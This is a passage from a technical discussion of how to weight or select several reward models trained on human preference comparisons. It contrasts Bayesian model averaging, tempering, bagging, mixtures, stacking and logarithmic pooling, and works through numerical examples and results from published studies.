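BMA can put nearly all its weight on one model even with little data, if the candidates differ enough. Bhide, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings*, studied a method in which a language model reads a description of a problem and writes many small statistical models for it. They asked for 250 models for each of three tasks, predicting the yearly losses of US counties from hurricanes, inland floods and wildfires. Each task had only 20 counties to learn from, yet the largest BMA weights were 1.000, 1.000 and 0.998. Stacking spread the weight over two or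 three models and predicted the held-out counties about as well as BMA did. With only ten held-out counties per task, though, a small loss of accuracy from concentration would have been hard to see.

With a short list of fixed reward models, credence eventually concentrates on the closest candidate, by the law of large numbers. When the candidates have many free parameters, this may not happen in any reasonable time. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which four input variables influenced the outcome. Their candidate models used between 0 and 50 variables and all assumed the same amount of noise at every data point, but half the points had no noise and the other half had noise with twice the average variance.

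The four-variable model was the closest in KL divergence and made the best predictions. Yet as data accumulated, the weight moved to models with many irrelevant variables, and the predictions were poor. Standard Bayes recovered only at very large sample sizes, and needed even more data when the models could use up to 100 variables. The results suggest that with unlimited variables it would never recover, although a simulation can't test that. When the noise really was constant, standard Bayes did very well.

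This happens because a blend of complicated models can imitate uneven noise, which no single model in the set can do. The blend therefore gets an excellent log score, better than the closest single model's, but predicts the average outcome badly. Grünwald and van Ommen conclude that standard Bayes is fine for anyone who only cares about the log score. They also acknowledge that they chose the example to cause trouble, and say that whether real data behave this way needs further study. Preference data do share some features with the example, since nearly everyone agrees on some pairs and hardly anyone on others. For a reward model, the log score on raters' choices is a means to a good policy, so a good log score alone is not very reassuring.

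### Swings between equally bad candidates

Now return to the original running example, in which half the raters choose each answer and the two candidates are equally wrong. Each choice of the brief answer multiplies the odds for Candidate 1 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each choice of the detailed answer divides them by 4. The odds are therefore

4^(brief wins − detailed wins).

In 100 comparisons, the surplus of wins for one side has a standard deviation of 10. A surplus of that size gives odds of 4^10, or about a million to one. More than a third of samples have a surplus of 10 or more, either way. A developer who collected another 100 comparisons from the same raters could easily get odds of a million to one in favour of the other candidate.

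More data makes this worse. Both weights stay between 1% and 99% only if the surplus is 3 or less, which happens in about 24% of samples of 100 comparisons but only about 2.4% of samples of 10,000.

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, analyse the same problem with a fair coin and two models, one with a 40% chance of heads and the other with a 60% chance. They prove that when two models are equally wrong and make different predictions, the weight on each tends to 0 in half of large datasets and to 1 in the other half. The weights settle on a sensible value such as one half only if the models are identical or overlap.

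Exact ties are rare in practice, but near-ties behave similarly until the dataset is very large. Yang and Zhu changed the first model's prediction from 40% to 42%, which made it slightly less wrong than the model that predicts 60%. The worse model still got a weight above 99% in 14.8% of datasets of 1,000 tosses, and in more than 1% of datasets at every sample size from 36 to 11,611.

The same is true of the small edge from before. Suppose μ is 0.01 nats and the differences d_i have a standard deviation of 0.3. After 1,000 comparisons, the log odds have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 9.5. The worse candidate gets more than half the weight in about one sample in seven, and more than 99% of it in about one in 16.

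Yang and Zhu found that strong support for the worse model occurs only when the two models err in opposite directions. If the models predict 40% and 42% and the truth is 50%, the better one wins. A weighted average can cancel errors in opposite directions, so credence weights are least reliable in the cases where combining the models would help most.

Biologists met this problem when reconstructing evolutionary trees, which they compare by how well each explains the DNA of living species under a simplified model of how DNA changes. Yang and Zhu point out that the Bayesian method often gives one tree almost 100% support from DNA and a conflicting tree similar support from the proteins that DNA encodes. In one simulation, they generated DNA for four species from a known tree and analysed it with a model that wrongly assumed the same rate of change at every site. With 1,000 sites, 3.8% of datasets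 gave more than 99% support to a wrong tree. With 10,000 sites, 16.6% did. The method eventually favours the true tree, but only with considerably more than 100,000 sites.

Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same instability in two prominent studies. The first compared nine versions of a standard macroeconomic model and gave one of them a probability of 0.99. Oelrich and colleagues resampled the data 1,000 times and recomputed the probabilities. In 35% of the resampled datasets, a single version got a probability above 0.99, but the winner varied among five versions. They note that the economists who reported the 0.99 used a different version for the rest of their article.

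The second study used brain scans of 25 people listening to speech to work out which of three brain regions receives the sound first. The published probability for one region was 1.00, but a noticeable share of the resampled datasets conclusively supported a different region.

Oelrich and colleagues also use linear regression to derive what makes the odds unstable. The log odds vary more from sample to sample if the models approximate the truth in very different ways, are flexible in ways they don't share, or assume less noise than the data contain. How wrong the models are has no direct effect, although very wrong models have more room to differ from each other.

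The first cause means that a diverse set of candidate reward models will have erratic credences, because candidates that disagree strongly have large differences d_i. The third corresponds to overconfident candidates, whose score gaps are too wide. Rescaling each candidate's scores to get the best log score before computing weights should therefore make the weights steadier.

### Priors inside each model, and near-copies

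The marginal likelihood also depends on the prior for each model's parameters, sometimes in ways unrelated to the model's predictions. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter whose estimate is likely to lie between −1 and 1, with a normal prior of scale 10. That prior is already nearly flat over this range, so widening its scale to 100 barely changes the fitted model's predictions, but it reduces the marginal likelihood by a factor of about 10. Widening the priors of five such parameters in the same way would reduce it by a factor of about 100,000.

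This problem affects candidates whose parameters are uncertain, such as a reward model with a Bayesian final layer. Scoring finished reward models on held-out comparisons avoids it, because their parameters are fixed and don't need to be averaged over.

Near-copies cause a simpler problem. Suppose the data favour neither candidate in the running example, so each has a weight of one half. The developer then retrains Candidate 1 with nine other random seeds and adds the nine new models to the set. If the copies make the same predictions as Candidate 1 and all eleven models have equal priors, each gets a weight of 1/11. The ten versions of Candidate 1, which predict a preference for brief answers, now have 10/11 of the total weight, and the predicted share of raters who choose the brief answer rises from 50% to 75%. The developer has learned nothing new about the raters, but the prediction has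 changed because Candidate 1 was cheaper to retrain.

The natural fix is to split one prior weight among the copies. But deciding what counts as a copy takes judgement. Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models came from five pretraining runs, and one could reasonably count them as 25 candidates, as five, or as one. Removing exact duplicates isn't enough. Bhide and colleagues discarded programs with identical code, but two programs can express the same statistical model in different code.

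Duplication matters most when the data don't yet clearly favor one model. Having ten copies of a model instead of one adds ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats to its log odds, but a rival with an edge of 0.01 nats per comparison offsets this after about 230 comparisons.

### The case for BMA over selection

BMA has a guarantee that doesn't depend on any candidate being true. Suppose the developer predicts each comparison with weights based on the earlier ones. Multiplying these predictions together gives

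p(D) = Σ_k p(M_k) · p(D | M_k),

which is at least p(M_k) · p(D | M_k) for every candidate k. BMA's total log score therefore falls short of the best candidate's by at most log(1/p(M_k)), where k is that candidate. With ten candidates and equal priors, this is 2.3 nats over the whole dataset, however large it is. A developer who always uses the current leader has no such protection, since the lead can change hands at the wrong moment again and again.

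BMA also keeps some weight on the runners-up in small samples. An edge of 0.01 nats per comparison gives weights of about 73% and 27% after 100 comparisons, whereas selection would discard the second candidate. In Grünwald and van Ommen's simulations, predicting with only the most probable model was consistently a little worse than averaging. This is a good reason to prefer BMA to selection by the same weights, but it doesn't show that BMA is a good way to combine models, because the guarantee compares BMA only with the best single candidate. In the example where 56% of raters choose the brief answer, the best single candidate is much worse than a plain average.

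Yang and Zhu consider another defence, that the extreme weights are the user's fault for leaving the true model out of the comparison. They accept this position as legitimate, but reply that such extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in a method of inference. The defence is also not much help in the open setting, where nobody can write down the true model.

### Tempering and bagging

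A tempered posterior raises the likelihood to a power η between 0 and 1, so the weights become proportional to p(M_k) · p(D | M_k)^η. With equal priors, this raises the odds to the power η. If η is 0.1, odds of a million to one become 4 to 1.

Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method chooses η from the data. It tries each value on a grid, predicting every data point from the earlier ones, and keeps the value with the lowest total loss. The main version uses the average loss of the individual models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, instead of the loss of their blend. A blend therefore gets no credit for predictions that none of its models could make alone. In the simulations with uneven noise, SafeBayes soon settled on the four-variable model and predicted far better than standard Bayes. When the assumptions held, it did only slightly worse.

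SafeBayes is a way to find the best single model more reliably, so it doesn't prevent concentration. At any fixed η, an edge of 0.01 nats acts like an edge of 0.01 · η, and the weights still eventually go to one candidate. The developer could let η shrink as data accumulate, for example by setting it to 100/n. This keeps the weights about as concentrated as 100 comparisons would make them, but somebody has to choose the 100, and the resulting weights are hard to describe as credences. Jewson reviews several other ways to set the exponent and notes that a single exponent can't generally give the right amount of uncertainty for every parameter.

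Bagging deals with the swings more directly. In *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, Huggins and Miller (2020) resample the original dataset many times with replacement, compute the credence weights on each resample, and average them. About 100 resamples are usually enough. They prove that for two equally wrong models, the bagged weight doesn't jump to 0 or 1. It is equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1 if the resamples are as large as the original dataset, and it converges to one half if they are suitably smaller.

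The improvement is also large when one model is better. If the better model's expected lead is two standard deviations, the standard method gives the worse model nearly all the weight in about one dataset in 50, while bagging gives it more than 90% of the weight in fewer than 7 datasets in 100,000.

Huggins and Miller tested bagging on the DNA of 13 whale species and a hippopotamus, using five models of how sequences evolve. For each model they took the smallest set of trees that held 99% of the probability. With standard weights, many pairs of models had almost no overlap between their sets, so their results contradicted each other. With bagging, every pair overlapped, typically by 30% to 50%.

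They list three drawbacks. Bagged weights are more cautious than they need to be when one of the models is true, the repeated fitting takes more computing, and the theory covers only independent observations. Finished reward models need little extra computing, because the developer can store each candidate's log score on every comparison and just add the scores up again for each resample. If several comparisons come from the same rater, resampling raters instead of single comparisons seems sensible, although the theory doesn't cover that.

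In a companion paper, *Reproducible Parameter Inference Using Bagged Posteriors* (2023), Huggins and Miller justify bagging with Jeffrey conditionalization, a rule for updating beliefs on uncertain evidence. This gives the weights a somewhat different meaning: each is roughly the credence one would have in a candidate, averaged over the datasets one might have collected. The weight still goes to a single candidate if that candidate has a consistent advantage, and near-copies still gain weight, because both effects are present in every resample.

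### A wider model

Another option is to add a model that the candidate set lacks. In the coin example, Yang and Zhu discuss giving some prior weight to a fair coin. In the running example, the equivalent is the third reward model, which scores both answers equally. In a sample where 55 of 100 raters choose the brief answer, it would beat Candidate 1 by about 5 million to one, even though it misdescribes every rater. Yang and Zhu report a similar difficulty with trees, where the added option may be biologically implausible, and they warn that the results become extremely sensitive to the prior.

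Yao and colleagues would ideally build a larger model that contains the candidates as special cases and connects them continuously. Oelrich and colleagues' analysis helps explain why this works better. Every model in a continuous family has close neighbours, so the data never force a choice between a few distant alternatives.

For reward models, a natural wider model is a mixture. BMA assumes that one unknown candidate produced all the choices, so the probability of the data is

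Σ_k w_k · Π_i p_k(y_i),

where p_k(y_i) is the probability that candidate k gives to the i-th choice. A mixture allows a different candidate to be behind each choice:

Π_i Σ_k α_k · p_k(y_i).

The α_k are shares of the choices, and more data makes their estimates more precise without pushing them to 0 or 1. Stacking with the log score chooses the α_k that maximise this product on held-out comparisons.

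The table gives the weight on Candidate 1 in two samples from the running example. The first sample comes from evenly split raters and, by chance, favors the brief answer by 10. In the second, 60% of the raters belong to the first team, and the sample matches the expected 56% exactly.

| Method | 55 of 100 choose the brief answer | 560 of 1,000 choose the brief answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard BMA | 99.9999% | over 99.99% |
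| Tempered, η = 0.4 | 99.6% | over 99.99% |
| Tempered, η = 0.1 | 80% | over 99.99% |
| Bagged, full-size resamples | 84% | 99.99% |
| Bagged, resamples of size n^0.75 | 71% | 95% |
| Mixture, best-fitting share | 58% | 60% |

Tempering and bagging help a lot with the chance surplus but much less with the steady edge, and only the mixture recovers the 60%. Huggins and Miller suggest resamples of size n^0.75 when the models are badly wrong and data are plentiful, but even then the weight will concentrate on Candidate 1 as n grows.

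*Predictively Oriented Posteriors* proposes a more general method with a similar aim. Its weights concentrate on a single parameter value if the model can reproduce the data, and otherwise converge to the spread of values that predicts best.

A mixture still can't correct an error that all its components make in the same direction. It also changes the argument for the weighted mean reward. If α_k is the share of choices that follow candidate k, then Σ α_k r_k is an average over people with different preferences rather than the expected value of one unknown reward. The developer now has to assume that a one-point difference matters equally to each group of raters, which their choices between pairs of answers can't confirm.

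## Stacking: choosing weights by predictive performance

Stacking is the general method for choosing weights by how well the combined forecast fits. The mixture in the last table was weighted this way, which is why it recovered the 60% share. Credence weights instead depend on how well each candidate fits alone. Statisticians introduced stacking in the early 1990s for averaging point predictions, and Yao and colleagues extended it to whole probability distributions.

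### Fitting the weights

The developer starts with a table that has one row per held-out comparison and one column per candidate. Each entry p_k(y_i) is the probability that candidate k gave to the response the rater chose. The stacking weights maximise the mean log score of the mixture,

(1/n) Σ_i log Σ_k w_k · p_k(y_i), with every w_k ≥ 0 and Σ w_k = 1.

This function is concave in the weights, so any local maximum is also a global maximum. A simple algorithm can find it, starting from equal weights. In each round, the algorithm divides each candidate's probability by the mixture's probability on every comparison, averages these ratios for each candidate, and multiplies the candidate's weight by its average ratio. It repeats this until the weights settle. At the solution, every candidate with a positive weight has an average ratio of 1, and the others have average ratios of at most 1.

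In the running example with evenly split raters, equal weights already solve the problem. The mixture gives each answer a 50% chance. Candidate 1's ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 when the rater chooses the brief answer and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 when the rater chooses the detailed one, which averages to 1. The mixture's log loss is 0.693 nats per comparison, the lowest any forecast can achieve with these raters, compared with 0.916 for either candidate alone.

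A real sample won't split exactly evenly. If a share s of the sample chooses the brief answer, the best weight on Candidate 1 is (s − 0.2)/0.6, for s between 0.2 and 0.8. With 100 comparisons, this weight has a standard error of about 0.08, so it usually falls between 0.42 and 0.58. Credence weights on the same data often reach odds of a million to one.

If the two candidates predicted 55% and 45% instead, the best weight would be (s − 0.45)/0.1. Its standard error would be 0.5, so it could easily end up at 0 or 1 by chance. This would do little harm, because the forecast would still be between 45% and 55%. A good reward model can get no weight because a similar one already covers what it contributes, so a stacking weight does not measure a candidate's quality.

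Entering every comparison in both orders leaves the stacking weights unchanged, whereas it squares the odds under Bayesian model averaging. If one rater contributes many comparisons, the stacking weights still tilt towards that rater's preferences. A developer who wants raters to count equally can average the log score within each rater first, then across raters.

### Getting held-out predictions from reward models

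As with credence weights, the predictions have to be on data the candidates didn't train on. The textbook version leaves out one data point at a time and refits every model without it. With 10 candidates and 50,000 comparisons, that would take 500,000 training runs. Yao and colleagues avoid refitting by reweighting random draws from each model's posterior distribution, but an ordinary reward model is a single trained network, so it has no such draws.

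A practical alternative is to divide the data into a few folds, such as five. The developer trains each candidate five times, leaving out a different fold each time, and chooses the stacking weights using the predictions for the omitted folds. They then retrain each candidate on all the data. The stacking weights therefore reflect the performance of a training recipe more than that of a particular network, and Eisenstein and colleagues found that two reward models trained with nearly the same recipe can choose quite differently among new responses.

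Fitting the weights on a separate set of comparisons, kept out of all training, avoids this problem. It also works for downloaded reward models, provided their developers didn't train on the same public data. This leaves fewer comparisons for training, but fitting a few weights takes far less data than fitting a network.

The data should be split to match how the combination will be used. If comparisons from one prompt appear in both the training and held-out sets, a candidate can score well by memorising what annotators liked about that prompt, so all of a prompt's comparisons should go in the same set. Each annotator's comparisons should also stay together, because a candidate that has learned the habits of 20 particular annotators will score higher on their other comparisons than on a new annotator's. To test both at once, the developer can keep only held-out comparisons in which the prompt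 and the annotator are both new, and discard those in which only one is.

The weights are fitted parameters, so the developer needs a further test set to get an unbiased score for the combination. With K candidates and n comparisons, the score on the data used to fit the weights is too high by roughly (K − 1)/n nats. For 10 candidates and 1,000 comparisons, that is 0.009 nats, about as large as the small differences between candidates in the previous section.

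### What the theory promises

In 2013, Clyde and Iversen interpreted stacking as a decision problem. The developer chooses a set of weights, and the payoff is the log score of the combined forecast on the next comparison. The best weights maximize the expected payoff under the true process. Because that process is unknown here, Clyde and Iversen replace the expectation with the average over held-out data.

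Le and Clarke prove that this replacement works in the limit. For any fixed weights, as n grows,

E[log Σ w_k p_k(y_next | data)] − (1/n) Σ_i log Σ_k w_k p_k(y_i | data without i) → 0.

They also prove versions for squared and absolute error, and note that the argument extends to leaving out several points at a time. The conditions for the log score include independent outcomes and a limit on how extreme the candidates' probabilities can be. On this reading, stacking weights are approximately the best choice for someone who wants a high log score, and they don't have to be interpreted as beliefs about which candidate is true.

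The theorem doesn't cover the open setting in Le and Clarke's strict sense, because there is then no true distribution under which the difference could converge. Even in the complete setting, they formally take the expectation over a weighted mixture of the listed models, which is an awkward substitute for a process outside the list. Finished reward models allow a simpler justification. If new comparisons come from the same source as the held-out ones, the average held-out score is an unbiased estimate of the expected score on new comparisons, whatever process produced the choices.

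The result also doesn't establish how fast the estimate improves or whether the best mixture is any good. The benefit is predictive accuracy on comparisons like the existing ones, but once a policy is trained on the scores, new comparisons will no longer resemble them.

### Simulations in which every model is wrong

In Yao and colleagues' clearest example, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and variance 1, written N(3.4, 1). The eight candidates are N(1, 1), N(2, 1) and so on up to N(8, 1). BMA converges on the closest candidate, N(3, 1), whose expected log score is 0.08 nats per observation below the best possible. Stacking spreads the weight across candidates. For example, a mixture of 60% N(3, 1) and 40% N(4, 1) has the right mean and falls only about 0.01 nats short. In repeated simulations, stacking had a higher log score than BMA at all but the smallest sample sizes.

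They also stacked the means, choosing weights to minimise the squared error of the average prediction. This worked for predicting the average but gave a broad, oddly shaped distribution, because many different sets of weights give a mean of 3.4. The log score avoids this problem because it depends on the whole distribution.

Next they fixed the sample at 15 observations and added more and more copies of N(4, 1). BMA gave the copies a growing share of the weight, and its predictions got worse. Stacking's predictions didn't change, apart from numerical noise, because a duplicate adds no new mixtures. In the running example, stacking would give the ten versions of Candidate 1 half the weight in total, divided arbitrarily among them, and its forecast would stay at 50%, whereas BMA's rose to 75%. The developer loses this protection if they stabilise the weights by pulling them towards equality,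 since equal weights on eleven models give ten elevenths to the copies.

In a second experiment, closer to real modelling, the outcome depended weakly on 15 variables. Each of the 15 candidate regressions used only one of them, so every candidate was wrong. Yao and colleagues compared seven methods on sample sizes from 5 to 200. Stacking on the log score did best at nearly every sample size. BMA always beat selecting one model, but its advantage disappeared as its weight concentrated on one model.

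They then changed the candidates so that the first regression used one variable, the second used two, and so on up to the last, which used all 15. The last was the true model, so the setting was closed. With enough data, stacking and most of the other methods put all their weight on the true model. BMA did not, even though it suits closed settings, because the broad priors on the regression coefficients penalised the larger models.

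Stacking was unstable in very small samples. Yao and colleagues found that their approximation to the held-out scores became poor when there were fewer than five data points per parameter. A reward model with billions of parameters would never have that many, which is another reason to use a separate held-out set, where only the K weights are fitted. They suggest putting a prior on the weights when there are many models. They also offer a method that needs less computation, which computes credence-style weights on many random reweightings of the held-out data and averages them, much as bagging does. This method was steadier than BMA but worse than stacking in the open setting.

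One of their applications involves yes-or-no choices, as preference data do. The task was to predict which of 3,020 surveyed households in Bangladesh with unsafe levels of arsenic in their wells would switch to a safer well. Stacking gave most of the weight to a flexible model with curved effects of distance and arsenic, but it gave 9% to a plain logistic regression, even though that is a special case of the flexible model. The flexible model predicted that, very close to a safe well, households became less likely to switch as the distance grew. Yao and colleagues attribute this to the way such curves fluctuate at the edge of the data. Including the simpler model flattened the trend slightly.

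### Averaged rewards are not averaged predictions

Everything so far concerns a mixture of predicted probabilities. Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning need a single score per response, and the natural choice is the weighted sum of rewards, Σ w_k r_k. This sum gives different predicted probabilities from the mixture, even with the same weights.

Write Δ_k for candidate k's score difference r_k(x, a) − r_k(x, b). Candidate k predicts that a share p_k = σ(Δ_k) of raters will choose a, so Δ_k is the log odds, log(p_k/(1 − p_k)). The averaged reward has a score difference of Σ w_k Δ_k and therefore predicts

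σ(Σ w_k Δ_k) = Π p_k^(w_k) / [Π p_k^(w_k) + Π (1 − p_k)^(w_k)].

The right-hand side is a weighted geometric mean of the candidates' probabilities, rescaled so that the probabilities of the two outcomes sum to one. Averaging the candidates' rewards therefore averages their log odds. Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation*, call this rescaled mean a logarithmic pool and the ordinary mixture a linear pool.

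The two pools can give very different forecasts. If one candidate predicts 99% and another 50%, equal weights give 74.5% in a mixture but 90.9% in a logarithmic pool. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) gives a more extreme example, where forecasts of 0.1% and 50% pool to about 3%, while a mixture would give 25%. An overconfident candidate has much more influence in the logarithmic pool. With half the weight, it can move a forecast of 50% arbitrarily close to 100% if its score difference is large enough, whereas in a mixture it can't move the forecast above 75%.

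With the normal distributions, by contrast, the logarithmic pool does better than a mixture. The pool of N(3, 1) and N(4, 1) with weights 0.6 and 0.4 is exactly N(3.4, 1), the true distribution, which no mixture of the eight candidates could match. The mixture with the same weights has the right mean but a variance of 1.24, because the gap between the two means adds to the spread.

Neyman and Roughgarden prove that the pool's log score beats the weighted average of the candidates' log scores by the same amount whatever the outcome, and that no other forecast has a larger guaranteed gain. For the forecasts of 99% and 50%, the gain is 0.256 nats whichever response the rater chooses. The mixture gains 1.28 nats if the rater makes the unlikely choice but only 0.06 otherwise. The guarantee compares the pool with choosing a candidate at random, so it doesn't show that the averaged reward is better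 than the best candidate.

They also describe when each pool is appropriate. The mixture gives the correct probability if one candidate, picked at random according to the weights, is right about the case at hand. This suits raters who belong to different groups. The logarithmic pool is the forecast that, if true, would make the candidates least wrong on average, and one can read it as averaging their evidence. It suits candidates that are noisy estimates of a reward people share.

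The same identity holds for the trained policy. With a KL penalty, the best policy for candidate k alone is proportional to π_ref · exp(r_k/β). Training on Σ w_k r_k, with weights that sum to one, gives a policy proportional to the product of these policies, each raised to the power w_k. This is a logarithmic pool of the policies the developer would have trained separately. Suppose Candidate 1's policy gives a brief, a medium and a detailed answer 70%, 25% and 5% of the time, and Candidate 2's policy swaps the first and last numbers. Choosing one of the two policies at random would give the medium answer 25% of the time, but the policy trained on the equally weighted average reward gives it 40% of the time, more often than either of the other answers.

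### Fitting weights for the averaged reward

If the developer is going to average rewards, the weights should be fitted in that form, by maximising

(1/n) Σ_i log σ(Σ_k w_k · Δ_ik),

where Δ_ik is candidate k's score for the chosen response minus its score for the rejected one. This is a logistic regression on the score differences, without an intercept, and it takes seconds to run.

The earlier mixture of raters shows what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the candidate set contains exactly the two reward functions behind the choices: the constant one, which makes half the raters choose at random, and the one with leads of ln 9, which the other half follow. Stacking finds the mixture weight of 0.5 and predicts every pair perfectly, but putting the same 0.5 into an averaged reward gives overconfident scores:

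| | True share | Mixture, weight 0.5 | Averaged reward, weight 0.5 | Averaged reward, weight 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 70% | 70% | 75% | 66% |
| B over C | 70% | 70% | 75% | 66% |
| A over C | 74.4% | 74.4% | 90% | 79% |
| Mean loss relative to the truth, in nats | 0 | 0 | 0.037 | 0.0045 |

The last column has the weight that logistic regression would find. That weight cuts the loss by a factor of about eight, to the lowest that any single reward function can reach.

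Yao, Carvalho and colleagues (2023), in *Locking and Quacking*, use stacking to fit the weights of a logarithmic pool for continuous outcomes, such as a temperature. The pool has a rescaling constant, an integral that normally has to be recomputed for every set of weights. They avoid computing it by using the Hyvärinen score, which depends only on the slope and curvature of the log density, so the constant drops out. They tested the method on two simple normal models, one with a fixed variance and one with a fixed mean, in four scenarios where one, both or neither was correct. The method was among the best of six in all four scenarios.

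The Hyvärinen score needs continuous outcomes, so it can't be used for a choice between two responses. It is also unnecessary there, because the normalizing constant is a sum of two terms and the ordinary log score can be computed directly. Yao, Carvalho and colleagues note that the log score is more efficient when it can be computed.

Rigollet (2009), in *Kullback-Leibler aggregation and misspecified generalized linear models*, analyzes this kind of fit. He combines a fixed list of functions on the log-odds scale and chooses the weights by maximum likelihood, without assuming that any combination is true. The fitted weights do almost as well as the best possible ones, and his bounds hold for finite samples, unlike Le and Clarke's asymptotic result.

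The rates he quotes for normally distributed outcomes indicate how much the unavoidable shortfall grows with flexibility. Ignoring constants, it is (log K)/n for matching the best single candidate and K/n for matching the best weighted sum. With K = 10 candidates and n = 1,000 comparisons, these are 0.0023 and 0.01. Requiring the weights to be non-negative and sum to one helps only when the list of candidates is long relative to the data. In the example where 56% of raters choose the brief answer, good weights beat the best single candidate by 0.147 nats, far more than the extra shortfall of about 0.008. If combining could gain only 0.005, selection would be the better choice at this sample size.

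A developer can set the weights without fitting them to choices. *Combining probability distributions* (2015) reviews two ways to do this. One makes the pooled distribution as spread out as possible, and the other keeps it as close as possible to the individual distributions. Neither uses human judgements, so neither can detect a bad candidate. The paper itself proposes a prior over the weights that data can update, which makes sense for a developer who has few comparisons but knows something about how reliable the candidates are.

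### Should the weights sum to one, or be positive?

Weights must be non-negative and sum to one when they mix probabilities, but not when they average rewards. Le and Clarke argue against both constraints, with an example in which the outcome is the sum of two unrelated effects and each model captures one. Under the sum-to-one constraint, each model gets a weight of one half, and the combined prediction is half as large as it should be.

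Reward models could easily be like this. Suppose one measures accuracy and the other tone, and raters respond to the sum of the two scores. A response that leads by 2 points in total is chosen 88% of the time, but averaging the scores gives it a lead of 1 and predicts 73%. Letting the sum of the weights vary fixes the forecasts. Changing only the sum doesn't change which response scores highest, and in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as changing the KL penalty β. Le and Clarke had two applications. For the area burned by forest fires, the best sum was 0.91 or 1.28, depending on how they built the models. For soil moisture, where the predictions were much better, it was close to 1.

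Negative weights are riskier. They can improve predictions, for instance when one candidate's score mostly reflects length and subtracting it corrects a bias in the others. But a policy trained on the combined reward is then rewarded for responses that the negatively weighted candidate scores badly. *REMOR* (2025), which trains a language model to write peer reviews, used a Bradley–Terry model to fit weights for several aspects of a review to human preferences. Some weights came out negative, which *REMOR* considered not sensible, so it required positive weights. One version also penalised large weights to limit overfitting.

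Negative weights are more likely when two reward models are nearly identical. Logistic regression may give one a weight of 5 and the other −4, which predicts almost the same choices as a weight of 1 on either. But where the two models disagree, their difference then has a large effect on the score. Requiring non-negative weights without fixing their sum is a sensible default for an averaged reward.

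### Evidence from real models

Equal weights can reduce accuracy when the candidates differ in quality. *CSPF* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined three public reward models and tested them on votes from a website where people compare chatbot answers. Each model's scores were standardised on training data before averaging. The average agreed with the voters 56.5% of the time, compared with 60.4% for the best single model and 54.6% and 48.6% for the other two. On a second collection of human preferences, the average was again less accurate than the best model, at 58.9% compared with 60.2%.

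Weights fitted to the votes could have shifted towards the best model. Zhang and colleagues' own method goes further by training a small network on the models' internal representations, and it reached 68.0% on the votes. The same kind of network trained on the best model alone reached 66.8%, so most of the improvement came from training the network, and adding the other two models contributed 1.2 points. A developer with enough comparisons to fit weights should also try using those comparisons to adapt the best candidate.

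*Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) compared learned and fixed ways of combining scores from several automated judges. On 2,000 examples, the learned combinations predicted preferences better than simple averaging. But the preferences came from 14 simulated personas, so the result is weak evidence about real raters.

The clearest counter-evidence comes from the hurricane, flood and wildfire tasks of Bhide and colleagues, where stacking spread the weight but predicted no better than BMA overall. The log scores on the held-out counties were:

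| Task | BMA | Stacking | Largest stacking weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurricane | −5.983 | −5.999 | 0.759, 0.238 |
| Inland flood | −370.340 | −370.340 | 0.588, 0.412 |
| Wildfire | −177.922 | −177.897 | 0.666, 0.334 |

On hurricanes, stacking moved nearly all the weight away from the model that BMA had chosen and did very slightly worse than BMA. On floods, it moved 41% of the weight to a second model, and the score stayed the same to three decimal places. Most likely, the two programs express practically the same statistical model, in which case the split is as arbitrary as the one among duplicate normals.

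Bhide and colleagues' version of stacking differs from the standard one in two ways that may have hidden an advantage. It includes a penalty that pulls the weights towards BMA's, and it replaces each held-out probability with a lower bound. This bound is looser for some models than for others, so a model can lose weight because its bound is loose. There was also very little data for choosing weights, with far more candidate models than training counties. They see the wider spread as a better representation of uncertainty, but acknowledge that their experiments don't show that it matches the real uncertainty.

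## Selecting one reward model, for all prompts or for each prompt

On the hurricane, flood and wildfire tasks, spreading weight over several models gained almost nothing. When the gain is that small, a developer may prefer to use only the best reward model. They can pick one for all prompts, or use a router, a program that picks one for each prompt or comparison.

### The case for a single model

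Selecting one reward model takes less computing than combining several. Scoring the same responses with four models of similar size takes about four times as much computing as with one. In *LASeR*, Nguyen, Prasad and colleagues (2024) trained a policy on maths problems and found that averaging the scores of four reward models took twice as long as using one model at a time.

With a single model, the developer also doesn't have to put different models' scores on a common scale. Best-of-n sampling picks the same response if the developer adds a constant to all the scores or multiplies them all by a positive number. In reinforcement learning, the spread of the scores still matters, but only relative to the weight of the KL penalty, which the developer has to tune anyway.

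Averaging reward models that score on different scales can make the results much worse. In *RLAR*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 50 leading reward models on 400 prompts from RewardBench 2, each with one good response and three bad ones. The best single model passed on 87.19% of prompts. The average of the top two passed on 87.44%, the average of the top ten on 77.89%, and the average of all 50 on only 51.51%, although a model picked at random passed on 78.39%. Mismatched scales probably explain much of this, since the averages used the models' raw outputs. The test for passing also depends on scale. If the good response leads the other three by equal margins, it passes only when that margin is above ln 3, or about 1.1 points, and averaging in models whose scores span a very narrow range can shrink a correct lead below that.

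An averaged reward can also favour a response that no candidate ranks first. In the earlier example with three answer lengths, training on the average reward made the medium answer the most common, although neither candidate's own policy favoured it. That compromise is sensible for length, but less so if the candidates disagree about whether to answer a dangerous question and the average favours a vague reply that neither helps nor refuses.

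Finally, a single model is easier to inspect. Developers can measure its residuals by length and topic, search for responses it overrates, and fix it. With a combination, they have to repeat some of these checks every time the weights change.

### The case against

Selection discards whatever the other candidates got right. In the running example, a developer who selects Candidate 1 predicts that 80% of raters will choose the brief answer when only 50% do. The resulting policy favours brief answers for everyone, although half the raters want detailed ones and there is no reason in the data to side with either half.

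A reward model with a low overall rank can still be the best on some types of task. Of Nguyen and colleagues' four reward models, the one based on Qwen ranked above those based on OLMo and Eurus on the RewardBench leaderboard. It scored 15 to 20 points higher than those two on reasoning, but nearly 40 points lower than either on chat.

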